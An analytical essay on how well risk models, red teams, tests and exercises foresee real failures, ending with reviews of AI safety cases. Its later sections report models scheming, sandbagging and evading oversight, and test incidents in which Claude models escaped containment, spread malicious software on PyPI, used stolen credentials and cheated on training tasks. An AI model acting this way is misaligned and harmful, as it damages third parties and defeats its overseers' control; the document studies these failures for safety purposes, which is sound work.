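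Three accidents are few, but they are some evidence that the prediction was too low for the world as a whole. At the predicted rate of one in 20,000, we would expect about 0.75 accidents in that time, and the chance of three or more is about 4%. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima once because a single event started it. Three reactors melted down there, so counting reactors would give five meltdowns, between six and seven times the prediction. However, the study was about American reactors, and only one of the three accidents happened in the United States.

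Benjamin and colleagues also tried to separate accidents with known causes from the rest. They counted only Fukushima as a known risk, because the study had not covered the poor control-room instruments at Three Mile Island, and the operators' errors at Chernobyl were outside the scope of existing analyses. That leaves one accident from a known cause in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's figure.

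This sorting is open to dispute. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some people would classify Fukushima as underappreciated. Three Mile Island is also hard to classify, because the study had ranked that type of accident highly. If we count it as known, the rate for known causes doubles to one in 7,500, well above the prediction. The total of three accidents is much firmer evidence than any division of them into known and unknown.

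### A margin for risk outside the model

Engineers routinely leave a margin for unexpected growth in a spacecraft's cost or weight. Benjamin and colleagues propose doing the same for its probability of loss. An organisation first sets a threshold, the highest total risk it will accept when the system goes into service. The modelled risk then has to be low enough to leave room for everything missing from the model:

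Highest acceptable modelled risk = threshold ÷ (1 + margin ratio)

The margin ratio is the unmodelled risk divided by the modelled risk. If the threshold is one loss in 100 flights and the ratio is four, the modelled risk can be no higher than one in 500. A system with a modelled risk of one in 200 would therefore fail, although it would pass if the margin were left out.

Benjamin and colleagues suggest a ratio based on how an organisation designs and runs the system:

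| Conditions | Margin ratio | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights or other cycles of use, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety before cost and schedule | About 1 | Delta |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety comes first and management is inclusive | About 2 | Shuttle, had it flown from the start with the improvements made after Columbia |
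| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety, hierarchical management | About 4 | Shuttle |
| The same problems in an extreme form | Up to 9 | Soyuz and Molniya |

Benjamin and colleagues also blame complicated connections between parts of a system, designs scaled up beyond what engineers understand, and poor oversight of work divided among several organisations. In 1999, for example, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because two organisations used different units of measurement. Benjamin and colleagues single out schedule and budget pressure as especially important, citing a method for estimating human error that multiplies the chance of a mistake by five when people constantly have too little time.

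All these factors are plausible, but four launch systems are too few to separate their effects. The Soyuz and Molniya rockets were new, rushed and among the first of their kind, any of which could explain their high ratio. For rockets without a risk model, Benjamin and colleagues also had to infer the known risk from the pattern of failures. Delta's record implied almost no unmodelled risk at first, although the table assigns its type a ratio of one. Delta also had an unusual advantage that partly explains its low ratio, since its engineers had replaced unreliable parts of an earlier rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches.

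Using a ratio also assumes that reducing known risks reduces unknown ones. Benjamin and colleagues argue that this often happens, because repairs tend to be general. After Columbia, for instance, NASA began inspecting the shuttle's surface in orbit, which could reveal damage from small meteoroids as well as from foam. They accept that a narrow repair wouldn't have this effect. Suppose the modelled risk is one in 500 and the unmodelled risk is four in 500, for a total of one in 100. If a narrow repair halves only the modelled risk, the total falls to about one in 111, but applying the same ratio again would give one in 200.

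Some risk analyses are too pessimistic. Jones reports that a NASA analysis gave Apollo less than a 5% chance of success, yet the programme landed six crews on the Moon and lost no one in space. Fear of failure may have made the engineers more careful, so the forecast might have been reasonable at the time. Multiplying its estimated risk of more than 95% by five would still not have improved the forecast.

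Even so, some margin is better than none for a new system, because using no margin means assuming that the model is complete. Everett and Dezfuli call a risk calculated in the usual way "scant evidence" of the actual risk. NASA required the companies carrying its astronauts to show by such a calculation that the chance of losing a crew during ascent was at most one in 1,000. Everett and Dezfuli estimated that chance at between one in 81 and one in 160 for the Falcon 9's next flight, based on its first 19 flights and rough figures for its escape system. The Falcon 9 later did better than they forecast, but the calculation NASA required could not have established the actual risk.

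A developer of the invented coding assistant shouldn't simply apply a factor of five to its own estimate. By the earlier calculation, the chance that at least one of its five links is false is already about 23%, and five times that is more than 100%. We also have no record for AI systems like the one for rockets from which to estimate a better factor. The developer could still set its limit on the modelled risk well below the total risk it is willing to accept, and reduce the gap only after a period of use in which it has found and repaired unexpected failures.

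### Root causes outside component models

One explanation for the gap is that risk models concentrate on parts, while people and organisations cause most failures. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding sorted the root causes of 54 failures and other serious incidents, mostly involving rockets and spacecraft. Human causes made up 87% and hardware failures less than 9%. Inadequate testing, weak systems engineering, and engineering and process errors together accounted for 63%. A random part failure was the sole root cause in only one case.

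The 1999 failure of a Titan IV rocket with a Centaur upper stage shows the difference between an immediate cause and a root cause. The immediate cause was that someone entered a wrong value in the flight software, which made the Centaur lose control of its roll and leave a satellite in a useless orbit. The mistake wasn't corrected before launch because the staff who checked the software didn't understand it well enough to catch it, the tests used default values instead of the ones for the flight, and people at the launch site didn't properly follow up when they noticed something odd. A model of how often valves and engines break would not have included any of these causes.

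The 87% partly reflects how Williams and colleagues defined a root cause. They identified what someone could have done to prevent each failure and treated not doing it as the cause. Almost any broken part can count as a human failure under this definition, because someone could have tested it more. The figure also isn't the share of risk that component models miss. A failure rate based on past launches already includes rockets that failed because of bad designs or careless work, even if the model records only which part broke.

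Williams and colleagues then tried to use their findings to forecast failures. Experts score a launch programme on 12 kinds of root cause, add up the scores, and compare the total with the totals for 21 past failures among 359 launches. As a test, they scored the Centaur from documents about its development in the 1980s. The method gave a 4.46% chance of failure, and the Centaur later failed once in 15 attempts, or 6.67%.

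The closeness of the two percentages is weak evidence for the method, because one failure in 15 is compatible with a true rate from well under 1% to about 30%. The method also can't produce a figure above 5.85%, the share of the 359 launches that failed, so even the worst possible programme would have received a predicted rate below the Centaur's actual rate.

The forecast of causes was much worse. Williams and colleagues gave the development programme high scores for poor communication, systems engineering and management, and zero for both software and engineering errors. When they scored the 1999 failure, software and engineering errors were among the main causes, while systems engineering and management scored zero. Only communication was a serious problem in both. They suggest that the causes changed because other organisations took over the Centaur between its development and the failure.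 A safety team that used the 1980s scores to set its priorities would have expected roughly the right number of failures but had no reason to check the software.

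## Red teams and software tests compared with later failures

The causes given in the Centaur forecast turned out not to matter. Red teams and testers, by contrast, know that the weaknesses they find are real. But a large system can have hundreds of weaknesses, and the ones a test exposes may not be the ones that later cause damage. Computer security and software engineering are good fields in which to check this, because engineers in both record what they found, where and when.

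### The attackers that banks prepared for

In the 1970s, banks took the encryption for their first cash machines from the defence world, along with its idea of an attacker. Designers expected highly skilled attackers who would break the code or tamper with messages between the machine and the bank. Anderson (1993), in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, compared this expectation with real frauds. As an expert adviser to hundreds of people suing British banks over withdrawals they said they had never made, he interviewed former bank employees and criminals and studied victims' statements.

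A journal version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail* reports that only two of the hundreds of documented failures involved a skilled attack of the expected kind. The main causes of the disputed withdrawals were program bugs, cards stolen from the post, and theft by bank staff.

Successful encryption probably explains little of why the record contains so few skilled attacks, because many banks had never put the protection in place. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own card transactions, and by late 1990 only 300 of their processing centres had installed the recommended secure hardware. One network of more than 40 banks protected its PINs with a completely insecure cipher for five years, and none of its auditors or consultants objected. A skilled attacker could have broken into many of these systems, but thieves had easier ways to get the money. Some skilled attacks may have gone unnoticed,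 so the count of two is a minimum.

The designers had considered dishonest staff. According to Anderson, they originally aimed to make systematic fraud impossible unless at least two employees worked together. They therefore earned the lowest grade of prediction for insider theft, but most banks missed this goal because their systems were badly implemented and their administration was chaotic. The secure hardware could warn that someone might be experimenting with the keys, but banks usually had no software to pass the warning to anyone who could act on it.

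Banks also misread the evidence that something was wrong. They argued that a security flaw in the computers would cause disputed withdrawals across the country. Most happened near the customer's home or workplace, so the banks blamed careless customers. But an employee who steals a card from the local branch will probably use it nearby too. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 staff that handed out cards and PINs at its branches could expect about two such thefts every working day. The banks kept no central record of complaints, so they had little chance of noticing these thefts.

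Their estimates of ordinary errors were just as poor. The British minister responsible for banks said in 1992 that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day, or one in 1.5 million. During the lawsuit the official figure rose in stages to one in 34,000, 44 times as high. Anderson guessed that the rate was one in 10,000.

Anderson says that security researchers tended to find simple blunders uninteresting and concentrated on subtle technical attacks. A red team of such experts could easily have the same bias. If the developer of the coding assistant hires people who enjoy defeating filters, they may spend a month on that and never check whether all the traffic passes through the filters.

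### Whether the faulty parts of a program stay faulty

If testers find most of a program's faults in a few modules (separately managed parts), they could conclude that these modules are badly built and will keep failing, or that the modules are now fixed. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, examined this question in two releases of a large telephone switching system.

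In the first release, 93% of the faults found before release were in modules that had no faults afterwards. In the second, it was 77%. The faults found after release were also concentrated, but in different modules. A tenth of the modules contained all of these later faults in the first release and 80% of them in the second. A manager who used the test results to choose which modules to watch would mostly have chosen the wrong ones.

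Two later studies of telecommunications software disagreed. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson) repeated the analysis on three projects. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) repeated it on five releases of another switching product and collected the figures from all three studies.

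| Study | Share of pre-release faults that were in modules with no later faults |
|---|---|
| Fenton and Ohlsson, two releases | 93%, 77% |
| Andersson and Runeson, three projects | 36%, 29%, 13% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues, five releases | 26%, 10%, 3%, 25%, 2% |

The studies defined later faults slightly differently. Fenton and Ohlsson included the first year of operation, while Galinac Grbac and colleagues had only the faults from site tests, which engineers run after connecting the system to a network. This difference doesn't explain the disagreement, because any extra faults from operation could only have lowered the percentages in the last row.

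Differences in testing effort might explain it. Suppose module A starts with 100 faults and module B with 20. If testers find 80% of the faults in each, they find 80 in A and 16 in B. That leaves 20 in A and four in B, so A is still the worse module. If they work much harder on A and find 95% of its faults but only half of B's, they find 95 in A and ten in B. That leaves five in A and ten in B, so B is now the worse module even though testing found far more faults in A.

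Neither the original study nor the first replication had data on testing effort, so nobody can check this explanation against them. But Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite another project in which 94% of the faults in the field came from modules that had not seemed fault-prone in testing. The same experienced developers used the same tools on the next project, but the pattern did not recur. The researchers there attributed the difference to how much reviewing and testing each project had received.

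Eight of the ten releases and projects in the table support the ordinary view that faulty modules stay faulty, so it is probably the better assumption when nothing else is known, though all ten came from telecommunications. A red team can improve on this assumption by recording the hours it spends on each part of a system. The developer can then tell whether a cluster of findings indicates a weak part or just a part that the team searched thoroughly.

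The second replication also provides evidence on whether tests match real use. Across its five releases, the correlation between a module's faults in function tests and in system tests, the two stages before release, was between 0.82 and 0.96. The correlation between pre-release faults and faults in site tests was between 0.27 and 0.88. A few very faulty modules strongly influence these figures, but test results seem to have predicted the results of similar tests better than they predicted faults in the more realistic site tests. Module size was an even weaker predictor, and its correlation with a module's total faults was between 0.06 and 0.37.

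### Where proofs stop

Some programs are formally verified, meaning that a computer has checked a mathematical proof that they do what their specification requires. This makes one step in the argument for a program's correctness extremely strong, so any remaining failures have to come from elsewhere.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that must stay consistent with one another even if messages arrive late or a machine crashes. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are hard to implement correctly. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for protocol bugs and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs had many.

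They did find 16 other bugs. Eleven were in what they call the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. The parts at the boundary were typically a few hundred lines of code, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

Most of the shim-layer bugs came from a mistaken assumption about the outside world. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, but sometimes only part had arrived, and the server crashed. Chapar's servers could receive the same message twice and apply an old update over a newer one. In another case, code generated from a verified function ran out of memory when one server had fallen far behind the others; the proof did not cover memory use.

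The specification bugs are harder to notice because nothing crashes. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the feature that stops it from carrying out a repeated request twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require that feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that applications could handle repeated requests themselves. Whether this counts as a bug is debatable, but a user who assumed that the proof covered repeated requests would have been wrong.

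Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, show a similar pattern. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) wrote a tool that generates random programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had to be wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced some incorrect code.

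One of the compilers, CompCert, was formally verified. The tool found six bugs in CompCert's front end, the part that reads the programmer's code, which the proof did not cover at the time. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of the machine left out a limit on the size of a number. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next program in the chain would catch numbers that were too large, and it did. The tool found no bugs in the verified middle section in about six years of computer time, although all the other compilers had bugs in theirs.

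This clean result has limits, because the same tool eventually seemed to run out of bugs in two major unverified compilers, and other methods then found many more (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020). The tool's biases had kept it from exercising some parts of the compilers. A red team that stops finding problems may likewise have run out of methods while weaknesses remain. For CompCert, the comparison with other compilers is better evidence than the six years, because the tool was built to find bugs in the section where CompCert had none.

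Bugs are concentrated at the boundary of the verified part because a proof establishes only that the program behaves as specified if certain assumptions hold. The computer checks every step of the proof, but it doesn't check whether the assumptions are true. If a developer wrongly believes that the network never delivers a message twice, that error can enter both the formal model and the code that handles messages, so the two match but are both wrong. Verification also removes bugs inside the verified part, so a larger share of the remaining bugs must lie outside it.

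Three research systems and one compiler are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed problems deeper in the operating system or the hardware. Even so, a prediction that the serious bugs would be at the boundary would have been right in both studies. That is unusually specific for a prediction about unknown failures. It narrows the code that deserves more testing from tens of thousands of lines to a few hundred, though it doesn't identify the bug. Fonseca and colleagues' tests of the boundary detect 13 of the 16 bugs, although they designed the tests after finding the bugs.

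The developer of the coding assistant could apply the same reasoning without a formal proof. If it has excellent evidence that its filters refuse every dangerous request on a list, more testing of the filters would add little. It should probably spend the next month checking that the list is right and that every request reaches the filters.

### How much one search covers

If two teams search the same software and find mostly the same flaws, one of them has probably found a large share of the flaws. Two studies from 2017 measured this overlap to help decide whether governments should keep flaws secret for spying or report them for repair, but the figures are equally useful for judging a red team.

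In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in two web browsers, the Android phone system and an encryption library. A second, independent party had also reported 12.7% of the flaws overall, 10.8% of those in the Chrome browser and 21.9% of those in Android. The paper's first version gave higher rates for the browsers, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's own testing software had produced automatically. The figures still miss some rediscoveries, because few people report a flaw once it is public.

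Ablon's RAND presentation, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, reports lower figures from a very different source. A private group gave RAND 14 years of data on 207 flaws for which it had developed exploits. In a typical year, other people found and published 5.7% of the flaws the group was holding. The share was under 1% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection is small and may be unusual. The group also wanted flaws that would stay secret, which could have lowered the rate.

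A red team can be right about every flaw it reports and still miss most of the flaws that attackers find. Suppose a system has 200 flaws that are equally easy to find, and a red team and a group of attackers each find 20 of them independently. On average, the two groups will have only two flaws in common. If the developer repairs everything the red team found, the attackers can still use the other 18 flaws they found.

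The calculation has the same weaknesses as capture-recapture, because some flaws are easier to find than others and teams have different specialities. Herr and colleagues compared each finder with everyone else who was looking, so a single red team would probably overlap with a single attacker less than 12.7% of the time.

Ablon suggests that a low overlap may mean either that there are a great many flaws or that each flaw is hard to find. The two cases have different consequences for the developer. If a system had ten flaws instead of 200, an overlap of 10% would mean that each side found about one. After the developer fixed the flaw the red team found, there would still be a good chance that attackers found another, but they could also find none. The number of findings helps distinguish the two cases, since a team that finds 20 flaws in a month is probably not testing a system with only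 a few.

Recent work with AI suggests that even well-tested software contains many flaws. According to HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 examined about 6,000 files of the Firefox browser in two weeks in early 2026 and produced 112 separate bug reports. HackerOne sells services for finding flaws, and not every bug is a security problem, but 112 is still a lot after decades of security reviews by many experts.

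AI may also have made overlap more common. In a message titled *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Samba developer Bagnall (2026) estimates that maybe a third of the file-sharing software's valid security bugs are now reported more than once. This is one developer's impression, and more overlap doesn't necessarily mean that searchers cover more of the software, because people who use similar AI models tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. Fixing the flaws they find is still worthwhile, since attackers can use similar models too. But a developer would learn more about what it has missed from a second team with different methods than from another copy of the same model.

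### Two disaster exercises

Emergency exercises test organisations and plans much as red teams test software. Two American exercises took place shortly before disasters that resembled their scenarios.

In July 2004, federal, state and local officials spent several days working through an imaginary hurricane called Pam. In the scenario, water poured over the levees and flooded New Orleans, about a million people had to leave, and more than 60,000 died. The exercise drew attention to how many people would be stranded and need rescue, shelter and medical care. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded most of the city and killed well over 1,000 people.

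The Pam scenario matched the flood and its main consequences, but only partly matched the mechanism. In the scenario, water flowed over levees that stayed standing. During Katrina, many levees and floodwalls broke, some before the water reached the top. An engineer who treated the scenario as a prediction might have asked for higher walls, but the city also needed stronger ones.

Officials had acted on part of the problem. After traffic jams during a real evacuation in September 2004, Louisiana improved its plan for using both sides of its highways for outbound traffic, and around a million people left the region before Katrina arrived. The evacuation is one reason Katrina killed far fewer people than the exercise had projected. But the planners had not finished arranging transport for residents without cars, and tens of thousands of people were stranded in the city.

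The second exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. Federal agencies and a dozen states responded to an imaginary influenza virus that spread from China and killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report in October warned of too little funding, confusion about which agency was in charge, and shortages of protective equipment and ventilators that manufacturers could not quickly fill. All of these problems appeared months later, when COVID-19 reached the United States.

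A different failure, faulty coronavirus test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was one of the most damaging early on. These were the first kits, and their faults delayed widespread testing by weeks in February 2020. A scenario about influenza was unlikely to draw attention to that weakness, because laboratories already had an established system for influenza testing. By February the government had done very little about the draft report's warnings, though it had only about three months between the report and the first American cases, which was too little time to build new mask factories.

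Both exercises predicted consequences better than causes. Almost any severe respiratory pandemic will create a shortage of masks, and almost any deep flood will strand people who can't drive away, so planners can prepare for both problems without knowing which virus will spread or which floodwall will break. But people remember these two exercises, like the famous accidents, because of what followed, so we can't use them to estimate how often exercises predict well.

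### AI findings and later attacks

The security company VulnCheck has made one of the few large comparisons between weaknesses found with AI and later harm. In the first half of 2026, it counted 1,061 software flaws that people had discovered with the help of AI and confirmed that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*). *AI finds plenty of security flaws but almost none of them get exploited* (Joos, 2026) adds that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become published entries and one had led to a confirmed attack.

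The figures show that a manager who knew only that AI had found a particular flaw would have had no more reason than usual to expect an attack on it. Precision was 1.3%, but the other 98.7% of the findings may still have been useful, because attackers had at most a few months to exploit the flaws, some attacks go undetected, and software makers often release a repair when they publish a flaw.

All of this concerns AI as a tool for testing ordinary software. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for AI models themselves, matching the weaknesses a red team found before release against a systematic record of failures in use. Individual incidents, including those of 2026, can show that a particular test missed something, but they aren't enough to calculate a hit rate. As with any other method, a developer would need a dated list of the weaknesses found and a full count of later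 failures. It would also need to record how long the red team spent on each kind of weakness, or it would have the same problem as the studies of telephone software.

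## What reviews and incidents show about AI safety cases

AI safety cases are too new, and the public record of AI failures too patchy, for anyone to calculate how often people correctly predict which part of a case will fail. But outside experts have reviewed a few of the published arguments and named the parts they distrust. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also each disclosed that something they had relied on was false, so we can check whether they or anyone else had doubted it in writing beforehand.

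### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company, even if it were misaligned. The argument has two branches. The first, a theory of harm, is that a misaligned model could do severe damage only if it had both basic situational awareness and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its surroundings, such as whether it is being tested. Stealth is the ability to pursue a goal without the model's overseers noticing.

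DeepMind supported the theory with published research and its own threat modelling, and the claim about Gemini with tests on simplified tasks. The claim about Gemini holds if the model lacks either stealth or situational awareness. If DeepMind were 90% sure that each was missing, and the two were independent, it could be 99% sure that at least one was missing. (They probably aren't independent, since both tend to improve as models do.) But the whole argument depends on the theory being right. If DeepMind were only 80% sure of the theory, the argument would support the conclusion with about 79% confidence. Nearly all the doubt would then be about the theory, so even perfect test results would raise that confidence to just 80%.

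DeepMind's researchers listed defeaters of their own, including several about whether human oversight would work. They called these defeaters important but still expected the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors, over about four months. They did not estimate how likely each defeater was or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. If one of the defeaters proved correct, their list would qualify as the lowest grade of prediction but not the second, which requires a ranking.

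### The outside review

Six reviewers then spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's case, or roughly four person-months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how they applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, to counter the natural bias of people who write a case to show that a system is safe.

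Their most damaging objection was to the theory of harm. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need the same skill. The reviewers gave counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary checks failed to stop a single change that could reach a huge number of computers or trades, and no stealth was needed.

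Both cases were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate scheming. They still count against the theory, because it depends on what oversight can prevent, and a process that lets a disastrous change through by mistake can hardly be relied on to stop a deliberate one.

The definition of "severe harm" is a bigger problem for the counterexamples. DeepMind's paper did not give one, so the reviewers counted an incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than half that amount, so only CrowdStrike meets their definition. Another DeepMind paper describes severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and perhaps neither accident would qualify. But a safety case with such a high threshold would give no assurance against another failure on the scale of CrowdStrike's, and most people who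 read that a model "could not cause severe harm" would assume they had that assurance.

Both accidents happened before DeepMind published its argument, so its researchers were in much the same position as the hospital teams that could have read their trust's incident reports but did not. It is worth spending an afternoon looking for past examples of anything that is claimed to be impossible.

The reviewers also asked whether each test result was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini was not reliably stealthy on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack top human-level stealth in actual use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. DeepMind had also not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). In the coding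 assistant's safety case, these doubts would apply to the links about whether the tests match real use and draw out the model's full ability.

### What structure added

Before starting the structured analysis, each reviewer read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts. The combined notes already contained many of the points that the team later worked out in detail, and the reviewers could tell at this stage that the case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance noticed more. However, the reviewers had studied the structured method the week before, which may have influenced this first reading.

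Over the next six weeks, the reviewers turned these doubts into objections that other people could check. They traced several ways a model used inside Google could cause severe harm, and compared the cited sources with the claims they were supposed to support. Two reviewers examined every step of the argument, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. The team also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that a safety case is inadequate. One built on DeepMind's own doubts about oversight, adding, for example, that AI systems may produce more work than people can realistically review, and that many copies of a system may make the same mistake at once.

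At the end of the review, the reviewers reread their first notes and found four significant doubts that the structured analysis had not developed. For instance, DeepMind had treated scheming as an ability that a model either has or lacks, although a model might have it in part. DeepMind had also considered whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. A team that discarded its first notes once the formal analysis began would have missed these doubts.

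Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether another six weeks of unstructured reading would have worked as well. Barrett and colleagues do say that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have quickly rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing information before doing more work. The first reading was therefore probably the most useful for the time it took, at least with experienced reviewers.

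They advise future reviewers to decide which parts of a case are weakest before looking at the developer's own assessment. Reviewers who see the developer's list first are likely to concentrate on its entries, as people in the fault-tree experiment concentrated on the branches they were shown. Separate judgements also produce two lists to compare.

The reviewers did not rank the weak parts of DeepMind's case. DeepMind had published no assessment of its confidence, and the reviewers thought that assessing confidence made little sense while the case had so many unresolved defeaters. This is reasonable, but it means that four person-months of expert work produced a detailed list of doubts with no forecast of which one would matter most.

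### The supports that METR trusted

METR's reviews of Anthropic come closer to predicting which part of a safety case will fail. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this is higher than its earlier rating of "very low".

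The METR reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

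Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Its feedback led to minor changes, and Jurkovic and colleagues kept all their conclusions.

This is a dated public judgement about which parts of a safety argument are weak, so later events can test it. If a future Anthropic model does serious harm and investigators find that the monitoring missed the signs, METR will have earned at least the second grade. The judgement also needs a date because METR put most trust in the limits on the model's abilities, and that support may be the first to fail, as soon as next year, because Anthropic's business is to make models more capable. Barrett and colleagues raised the same concern about DeepMind, whose developers were trying to build many of the abilities that DeepMind had described as missing in its safety case.

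METR also questioned another part of the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, the warning system failed without causing any harm.

### Keeping a record of defeaters

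People can later check whether reviewers foresaw a failure only if the reviewers recorded their doubts in a usable form. Barrett and colleagues attached each doubt, or "defeater", to the step it challenged on a diagram of DeepMind's argument. If a step fails, anyone can look up what the reviewers had said about it. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that if a defeater stays open in a safety-critical case, someone should assess the risk and someone should formally accept it. The Nimrod's safety case listed the fatal hazard as "Open" and "Unclassified", and this rule would at least have required a named person to deal with it.

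A follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), is about the people who approve a system on the basis of a safety case. Each decision-maker writes a short statement that they understand enough to make the decision, supported by tests of whether they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to predict, challenge it and revise it. The statement also lists what the person does not understand and whether that matters. A feeling of unease also counts as a reason to search for a defeater.

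Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They reused parts of DeepMind's scheming argument, but while developing the company's case, they withdrew the inherited support for oversight and changed the related defeaters. They also added challenges about timing, such as how long the company would take to respond after detecting a problem, and what it would do about code already in shipped products.

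Recording unease makes sense because premortems seem to help most when people have been holding something back. But an entry such as "I was uneasy about oversight" is too vague to be much use unless it leads to a specific mechanism. The method is also largely untested. Barrett and colleagues designed the tests for decision-makers but did not give them to anyone, and because the company was invented, there is no way to tell whether the defeaters they found would have mattered.

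A record should also show which doubts a developer has dealt with. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with an account of how they differed. If the model had caused harm in April, readers could have checked which of METR's doubts remained after the revision.

### Tests with an unexpected internet connection

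In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests. The company had searched its records after OpenAI reported that several OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the environment used to test Claude open to the internet.

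In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden data from a target computer and was told that it had no internet access. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target.

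These incidents disproved the assumption that the test environment was sealed. Anthropic had begun a company-wide effort to improve security in April, and had been using its models to look for weaknesses in its own isolated environments. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For containment, the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. No earlier Anthropic document appears to list a wrongly connected third-party test as a danger, so its foresight does not earn even the lowest grade. Both groups in the London warfarin workshops similarly paid too little attention to the boundary with other organisations.

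The incidents also disproved the assumption that the models would behave acceptably if containment failed. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real, which it calls biased reasoning, and were recklessly willing to cause harm to complete the task. It had described milder forms of both faults in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Claude Fable 5, for example, had found reasons to fix prices in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials.

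For the models' behaviour, Anthropic earned the lowest grade. It did not earn the second, because its checks before release had not shown that the problem was so severe. It earned part of the third because it had described milder forms of the same faults, and part of the fourth because it had made some attempt to act. The company suspects that the incidents came partly from flawed training tasks that a model could complete more easily by cheating, or only by cheating. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, and it flagged over 10% of those in use for repair. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks as false alarms, so some flawed tasks stayed in use.

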